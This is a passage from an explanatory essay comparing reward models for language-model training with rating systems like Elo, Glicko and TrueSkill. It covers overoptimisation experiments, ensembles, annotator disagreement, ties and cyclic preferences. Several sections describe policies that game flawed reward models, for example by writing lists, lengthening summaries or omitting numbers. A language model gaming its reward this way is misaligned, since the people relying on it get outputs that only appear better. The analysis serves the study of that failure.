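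But the useful answer's advantage falls from −0.15 to −0.23. The method still subtracts the plain group average, which the unreliable 20.0 has inflated, from every score, and it now divides by a smaller number than before. Leaving out the doubtful score would have lowered the average to 5.3, well below the useful answer's score.

The method also seems to overestimate the noise variance by a factor of four, because it converts an interval to noise by dividing its full width, rather than its half-width, by the normal quantile. If the true noise variance averages more than a quarter of a group's variance, the estimate of $V$ falls to nearly zero and the policy learns almost nothing from that group.

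The experiments described earlier tested the reward model but not the weighting. On all three datasets, the model's intervals picked out reliable scores better than the competing methods did.

Down-weighting and penalties treat uncertain low scores differently. A smaller weight brings any advantage closer to zero, so training pushes less hard against a response that may have been underrated, whereas a penalty lowers that response's score further.

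### Experiments on overoptimisation

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true quality of thousands of responses, which would be very expensive with human judges. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models' scores and measured the results with the gold model.

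They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(a-bd),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(a-b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=a/(2b)$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

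A KL penalty didn't improve the trade-off in these experiments. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty only made training stop earlier. We'd expect this because the penalty applies equally to reliable and unreliable scores, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to their settings. Leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons.

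Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with ensembles of five reward models and flipped 25% of the labels to simulate annotator disagreement. With best-of-$n$ and 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, but averaging the scores did when the labels were noisy.

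Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced quality substantially. With noisy labels, the variance among the ensemble's members grew to about 2.5 times its starting level when the policy trained on their mean score, but by only about 20% when training penalised that variance.

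Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with preferences from real people. Ensembles helped, but averaging their members' scores usually worked about as well as any cautious rule, and using the lowest score was generally worse. In best-of-$n$ tests on summaries, responses picked by a single large reward model scored higher than the starting policy's 85.3% of the time under a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately.

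The policies also exploited faults that every member shared. About 8% of the answers in one dataset were lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward models scored factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries and left out the numbers. The members agreed that these changes were improvements, so the spread in their scores did not reveal the problem, and a penalty based on that spread would have done little.

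The two sets of experiments probably disagree because their errors differ. Flipping labels at random creates mistakes with no consistent direction, and models trained from different seeds will fit them somewhat differently. If annotators tend to prefer longer summaries, that preference pushes every model in the ensemble in the same direction, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that averaging cannot correct this.

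### Accurate judges can train worse policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested reward models that write their verdicts. These were language models trained to read two stories and pick the better one. Some judges gave only an answer, and others wrote out their reasoning first. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on pairs of Reddit stories ranked by votes, served as the gold standard. Story-writing policies kept generating new pairs and learned from the smaller judges' choices.

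At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did on a fixed test set. But policies trained by the answer-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The average gap was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67%. These policies lost an average of 60 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 130 for those trained by reasoning judges. In another test, a reasoning judge that was right 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge that was right 82.3% of the time.

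This comparison is not clear-cut. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the gold judge answered without reasoning, like the judges that came out ahead. A different model preferred the stories from answer-only training in only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, 94% of those stories began with the same line, which is a poor sign for creative writing.

Accuracy on a fixed test set is not enough to choose a judge for training. Larger judges helped, even when they were larger than the policy. Too much caution also hurt results. Reducing the method's equivalent of $\kappa$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1122.

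### How far can the data take a policy?

A developer who limits the KL divergence has to decide where to set the limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate it to the number of comparisons, $M$. They assume that quality varies normally among responses. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the average gain from a policy within a KL divergence of $D$ is then at most

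$$\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The best of $N$ normal draws is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above average. Once $D$ exceeds $\ln(1+2pM)$, moving further from the starting policy can't raise this limit and risks overoptimisation. The useful distance therefore grows by only about 2.3 units of KL divergence for each tenfold increase in data.

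Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57%. A curve based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the data for that model don't determine the exact shape.

The proof assumes that each response's quality is independent of every other's, as in a rating table, so comparing two texts provides no information about a third. Real reward models learn far more than such a table can, so the good fit supports the rule better than the proof does. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses, so the rule still needs testing with human preferences and full policy training.

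### When players exploit their ratings

Chess players can also raise their ratings without getting better at chess. Until October 2025, FIDE treated any rating gap above 400 points as 400. The stronger player's expected score could never exceed 92%, so with a K-factor of 10 every win earned at least 0.8 points. ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, gained nine points by winning 11 games in weaker tournaments against opponents rated no higher than 2250.

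FIDE then removed the cap for players rated 2650 or above. Jeff Sonas calculates the effect in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025). Players rated 2600 to 2799 had scored 96.5% in 199 games against opponents rated below 2000, or about 12.5 points out of 13. Their expected score was 12 under the old rule and is 13 under the new one, so a typical result that used to gain them 5 rating points now loses them 5. This gives players rated 2650 or above a reason to avoid weak opponents. Sonas suggests that a cap of 500 or 600 points might have matched actual results better.

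Tracking uncertainty would not have closed this loophole. Nakamura had played so many games that his rating deviation would have been small. The error was in the formula's forecast for lopsided games. It did little harm while such games were rare, but anyone who could choose to play them could exploit it. A policy can exploit a reward model's rare errors in the same way.

A cautious score can create its own incentives. The Xbox players who stopped playing to protect their ratings did protect them, because TrueSkill adds uncertainty only per game, so a player who quits keeps the same $\mu-3\sigma$ indefinitely. Glicko would remove that protection because it increases RD over time. With the drift used in the last section, a year away would raise the RD of a player rated 2000 from 50 to 130, and the rating minus three RDs would fall from 1850 to 1610.

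Designers can prove that a rating system prevents some kinds of exploitation. Glicko-2 can reward deliberate losses, and Pokémon Go players exploited this. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* proves that losing on purpose can't raise a player's rating in its own system, Elo-MMR, because a better rank in any past contest, with everything else unchanged, would have made the player's current rating higher. The proof works because the weight given to a past contest doesn't depend on how well the player did in it. However, it assumes a fixed list of contests entered, so it doesn't cover players who protect a rating by not competing.

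The variance penalty offers no such guarantee, because a better response can get a lower score if it is also more unusual. At $\kappa=0.5$, reducing $\sigma$ from 1.0 to 0.2 raises a penalised score by 0.96, almost as much as an extra unit of quality would. Training can therefore reward a policy for writing texts that resemble the labelled ones, even if they are no better.

### Penalised responses need new labels

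A newcomer on Xbox Live can raise a displayed score of 0 by playing, but a response with a large penalty has no similar way to raise its score. Training makes the response less likely, so annotators who compare the policy's outputs rarely see anything like it, and its $\sigma$ and penalty stay large. This was bound to happen in Coste and colleagues' experiments because nobody collected new labels while the policy trained.

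Sometimes a few more labels would be enough to change the ranking. At $\kappa=0.5$, response B needs a $\sigma$ below 0.8 to overtake response A. If B's mean stayed at 2.6, about three comparisons with A, each judged by a different annotator, would bring $\sigma$ below that threshold. The labels might instead show that B was overrated, in which case the penalty was right. Without them, training favors A even though B may well be the better response.

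Developers therefore shouldn't use the penalty to choose which responses annotators see. The version of Hahami and colleagues' formula with a plus sign is more useful for that. At $\kappa=0.5$ it scores B at 3.6 and A at 2.04, so B would go to annotators first, while the policy continued to train on the cautious scores.

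## What kinds of doubt does a rating deviation miss?

Suppose half of all raters always prefer answer A to answer B, and the other half always prefer B. After 10,000 votes, Bradley-Terry gives the two answers equal scores, with a standard error of 0.02 natural units on the gap, or about 3.5 chess points. The 95% interval for A's win rate runs from 49% to 51%. That forecast is right for a rater picked at random, but each individual rater will choose A either every time or never. As in the earlier five-player example, the rating deviation (RD) can shrink toward zero while the model leaves out something important, in this case the split between two kinds of rater.

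If each person votes once, a 50% split looks the same whether half the raters firmly prefer each option or every rater flips a coin. Asking people twice would separate the two cases, since committed raters would repeat their choice and coin-flippers would repeat theirs only half the time. A rule based on expected information gain would never select the repeat question, because the model has no uncertainty left about the 50% split.

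### Unreliable raters or different tastes?

The standard reward model assumes that all annotators share the same preferences, as Liu and colleagues note in their review of RLHF. One way to relax this is to let raters differ in reliability. In *am-ELO*, Liu and colleagues give each annotator $k$ an ability $a_k$ and set the chance that this annotator picks model $i$ over model $j$ at

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_k(R_i-R_j)}}.$$

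An annotator with a high ability nearly always picks the better model, one with an ability of zero picks at random, and one with a negative ability tends to pick the worse model. On votes from 42 Chatbot Arena users, the chance that a randomly chosen win had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen loss rose from 0.749 under Elo to 0.758 with annotator abilities included. When the researchers corrupted some annotators' votes, for example by swapping winners and losers, nearly all of those annotators got negative abilities.

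The formula alone can't show which annotators are right, because reversing the sign of every ability and every rating leaves the forecasts unchanged. Without a constraint to prevent this, five training runs apparently produced one ranking twice and its reverse three times. The method therefore requires the abilities to sum to 1, which in effect assumes that most annotators label responsibly.

Suppose 51 of 100 raters prefer A, 49 prefer B, and each picks their favourite 90% of the time. The fit gives A's supporters an ability of 0.5 and B's supporters an ability of −0.5, and puts A well ahead. If two of A's supporters switch to B, B comes out equally far ahead, and the remaining A supporters become the "anomalous" annotators. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their ability term mainly captures how well someone discriminates between models and agrees with other annotators, so an unusual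 taste can look like bad labelling.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu and colleagues predict a rater's reliability from traits such as age, education and familiarity with language models. Estimating reliability uses up some of the information in the votes, so the intervals for the rewards widen, as they should. In simulations with 600 comparisons, the 95% intervals contained the true rewards about 95% of the time.

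The simulated raters all shared one reward function, though, as the method assumes. On real feedback from 1,500 people, the method found that those somewhat familiar with language models were more reliable than the baseline group. That could also mean their tastes were closer to the majority's. If two groups want different things, the method has to treat one as less reliable, and its intervals will describe a reward that the groups don't share.

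### What the average hides

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, including who the rater is. They prove that if people compare every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks responses by their Borda count, the average chance of beating the other responses, regardless of how strongly people feel.

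Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant leaves 80% of users worse off by one unit of value and the other 20% better off by ten. The average user gains 1.2 units, but the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of its comparisons. After 10,000 votes, that answer scores 1.39 below the alternative, with a standard error of 0.025.

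A better method of fitting the scores wouldn't solve this, because comparisons don't in general contain enough information to recover average value. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, C, B and the other half rank them B, C, A, so that every pair splits 50–50. C is the best answer on average if everyone finds it nearly as good as their favourite, and the worst if everyone finds it barely better than their last choice, but the votes are the same in both cases.

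Distributional preference learning is designed to at least detect such disagreement. It gives each response a mean and a spread, which are trained with Thurstone's formula (another version predicts a full set of probabilities). The spread describes how much opinions of a response differ, so it needn't shrink with more data. A network can learn the spread because a divisive response beats strong responses, and loses to weak ones, more often than a safe response with the same mean does.

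Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They did not tell the model which criterion the raters had used for each comparison. The responses' means accounted for 0.89 of the variation in value for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined, so the model did detect the hidden mixture.

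They also used prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution cut this to 13% in the better version. Without this cautious scoring, the same model did worse than the standard one, at 32%. It was also slightly less accurate about helpfulness, at 66% against 68%.

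### What does a tie mean?

Elo and Glicko count a tie as half a point, while TrueSkill uses a fixed draw margin. Neither method works well for correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and can often consult chess programs. About 95% of games between top correspondence players are draws.

Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, gives a win, a loss and a draw for player $i$ the weights

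$$e^{\theta_i},\qquad e^{\theta_j},\qquad e^{\,b_0+(1+b_1)(\theta_i+\theta_j)/2}.$$

The probability of each outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all three. If $b_1$ is positive, stronger players draw more often. The values that best predicted games from the ICCF, the correspondence federation, imply a 42% chance of a draw between two players rated 1500 and a 95% chance between two rated 2500.

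Under that model, a player rated 2700 beats one rated 2300 in 7.6% of games, loses 0.8% and draws the rest. The stronger player wins ten times as often as they lose, as a 400-point lead should imply. But counting draws as half points gives an expected score of 0.534, which Elo's formula converts to a lead of only 24 points. After 1,000 games between the two, the nominal standard error of that lead would be 11 points. A 24-point lead would predict their next game against each other well enough, but if both played opponents rated 1500, their scores would put them 76 points apart, so no single gap fits both sets of games, however small the RD becomes.

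Under Glickman's formula, a draw between two equally rated players would raise both ratings, because strong players draw more often and the draw is therefore evidence that both are strong. Two friends could then raise their ratings by agreeing to draw. Glickman overrode this part of the update so that such a draw changes neither rating.

The ICCF also rejected the best-fitting values, partly because they would have put many top players above 3000 and barely changed ratings after draws between them. The version in use since 2023 assumes that 60% of games are drawn at a rating of 1500 and 80% at 2500. The ICCF gave up some predictive accuracy to get ratings that players would accept.

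On language-model leaderboards, a draw may depend more on the question than on the models. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of votes, 30% to 40% of which were draws. They tested how well four rating systems predicted every result, including draws, with and without rating updates for draws. Skipping those updates raised accuracy by an average of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. These are relative gains; on one dataset, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference.

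Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly affected how often they drew. If two models both answer an easy question correctly, we learn little about which would do better on a hard one.

This is a reason to discount ties when rating models, but it doesn't carry over directly to reward models, which score responses. If an annotator finds two answers to an easy question equally good, the tie is useful evidence about those answers. A reward model trained without that evidence might learn to score one of them higher for its style.

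### Preferences that go in circles

Suppose 90% of raters prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and 90% prefer C to A. A single score would have to put A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and so predicts 50% for every pair. More votes in the same proportions shrink the estimated uncertainty in the scores but leave the predictions at 50%.

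Cycles can arise without anyone being irrational. If a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, each rater is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. A single rater can also produce a cycle by weighing several qualities. *Paired Comparisons for Games of Chance* (Cowan, 2023) describes players with three skills, where whoever is better at two of them wins. A player with skills (3, 3, 3) loses to (4, 4, 1), who loses to (5, 2, 2), who loses to (3, 3, 3). A rater who compares answers on accuracy, clarity and brevity could produce the same kind of cycle.

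Like Elo2k, a reward model can represent cycles by giving each item several numbers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose the General Preference Model, which in its simplest form gives each response two numbers, $(u,v)$, and sets the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ at

$$u_iv_j-v_iu_j.$$

If $v=1$ for every response, this reduces to $u_i-u_j$, the score difference in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If we instead place three responses evenly around a circle of radius 1.6, each beats the next about 90% of the time. Larger versions add more pairs of numbers. The language model still processes each response only once, whereas a model that processes two responses together needs a separate pass for every pair of responses.

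Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of cycles by ranking responses on a different quality in each comparison. Their model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, while Bradley-Terry predicted 50% to 63%. Giving each response a single score can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so 63% is close to the limit. The test shows that the new model can represent cycles, but not how common they are in people's preferences, because the researchers constructed them.

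On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. These are the best results from several vector sizes. RewardBench mostly tests one pair of responses per prompt, so the gains probably come from the model's extra flexibility rather than from handling cycles.

The results from policy training are less favourable. Policies trained with the new model had higher raw win rates in all 12 matched comparisons with Bradley-Terry. They also wrote longer answers, and after a correction for length they did worse in 10 of the 12.

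### Luck and careless labels

Under Bradley-Terry, a large enough lead makes a win almost certain. Cowan considers a game that is sometimes chess and sometimes a coin flip. If $\gamma$ is the share of games that skill decides, the stronger player's chance of winning is

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2}+\frac{\gamma}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

With $\gamma=0.8$, even the world champion can't win more than 90% of the time. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which gives the same formula with $\gamma=0.9$.

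The new curve matters most after an upset. If a player loses to someone rated 800 points lower, Elo with $K=32$ takes away 31.7 points. A gradient step on the curve with $\gamma=0.8$ takes away only 2.3, because the result was probably a coin flip. Under this curve, a player can lose at most 16 points in a game, which happens after a loss to an opponent rated 191 points lower.

Cowan's system replaced Glicko-2 in the online card game Duelyst II. Its log loss was 0.6613 with $\gamma=0.8$ and 0.6559 with $\gamma=0.9$, compared with 0.6625 for Glicko-2. But each figure covers only the matches in which that system's uncertainty about both players' ratings was fairly low, so the three figures come from different sets of matches. The game used $\gamma=0.8$ despite its higher loss because that setting gave steadier rankings at the top and players hate losing many points to bad luck.

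Careless clicks by annotators can distort scores in the same way. Suppose slips keep every win rate at or below 95%. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that A will beat C 98.8% of the time, which is above that limit. The fit has to compensate by shrinking the gaps between scores. During training, a single slip on a pair with a very large score gap also changes the weights almost as much as any label can.

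A curve that allows for slips reduces that push, but it also weakens useful corrections. If the reward model badly overrates a response, an annotator's rejection of it looks like a slip. Rejections from several annotators would be much harder to dismiss.

A rating system can adjust for luck that has been recorded. In *Adapting Skill Ratings to Luck-Based Hidden-Information Games*, Chakraborty, Maitra and colleagues (2025) adjust ratings in the card game rummy for the quality of each player's opening hand. They tested this on 270,000 simulated games. However, they argue that the weight on the hand must be positive, and their tuning chose a negative one, so the results only weakly support the correction. The idea is still sensible. For example, a developer could record which answer appeared first on the screen and estimate how much that position helps.

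### When is one score enough?

Single scores need less data than richer models, and *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* found that they often predict better even where the Bradley-Terry model is false. *am-ELO* found that accounting for annotators' abilities improved predictions only slightly. A policy that gives everyone the same answer also needs an overall ranking, so even with a detailed account of disagreement, someone must still decide how much each group should count.

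A richer model is worth using if the pattern it adds shows up in real votes. A developer could test for differences in taste by showing some pairs to the same person twice, weeks apart, and also to other people. If raters repeat their own choice 85% of the time but match each other only 65% of the time, they have stable differences that a shared score can't represent, because careless clicks alone would lower both figures equally.

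Detecting a cycle requires all three comparisons among the same three answers, with many votes on each. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must multiply to 1. If each is 2 to 1, the product is 8, and with enough votes chance can't explain the difference. To measure careless clicks, the developer could include some pairs where one answer is obviously wrong. If annotators choose the wrong answer in 5% of those pairs, the outcome curve should level off near 95%.

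The richer model should then predict new votes better than a single-score model with the same network, data and tuning. Better prediction may still not improve a policy, as the length-corrected results for the General Preference Model suggest. The benefit is clearest when the policy can act on the difference. For example, if raters are split evenly between A and B, any single answer disappoints half of them, but a policy that first asked which kind of answer the user wanted could satisfy nearly everyone.
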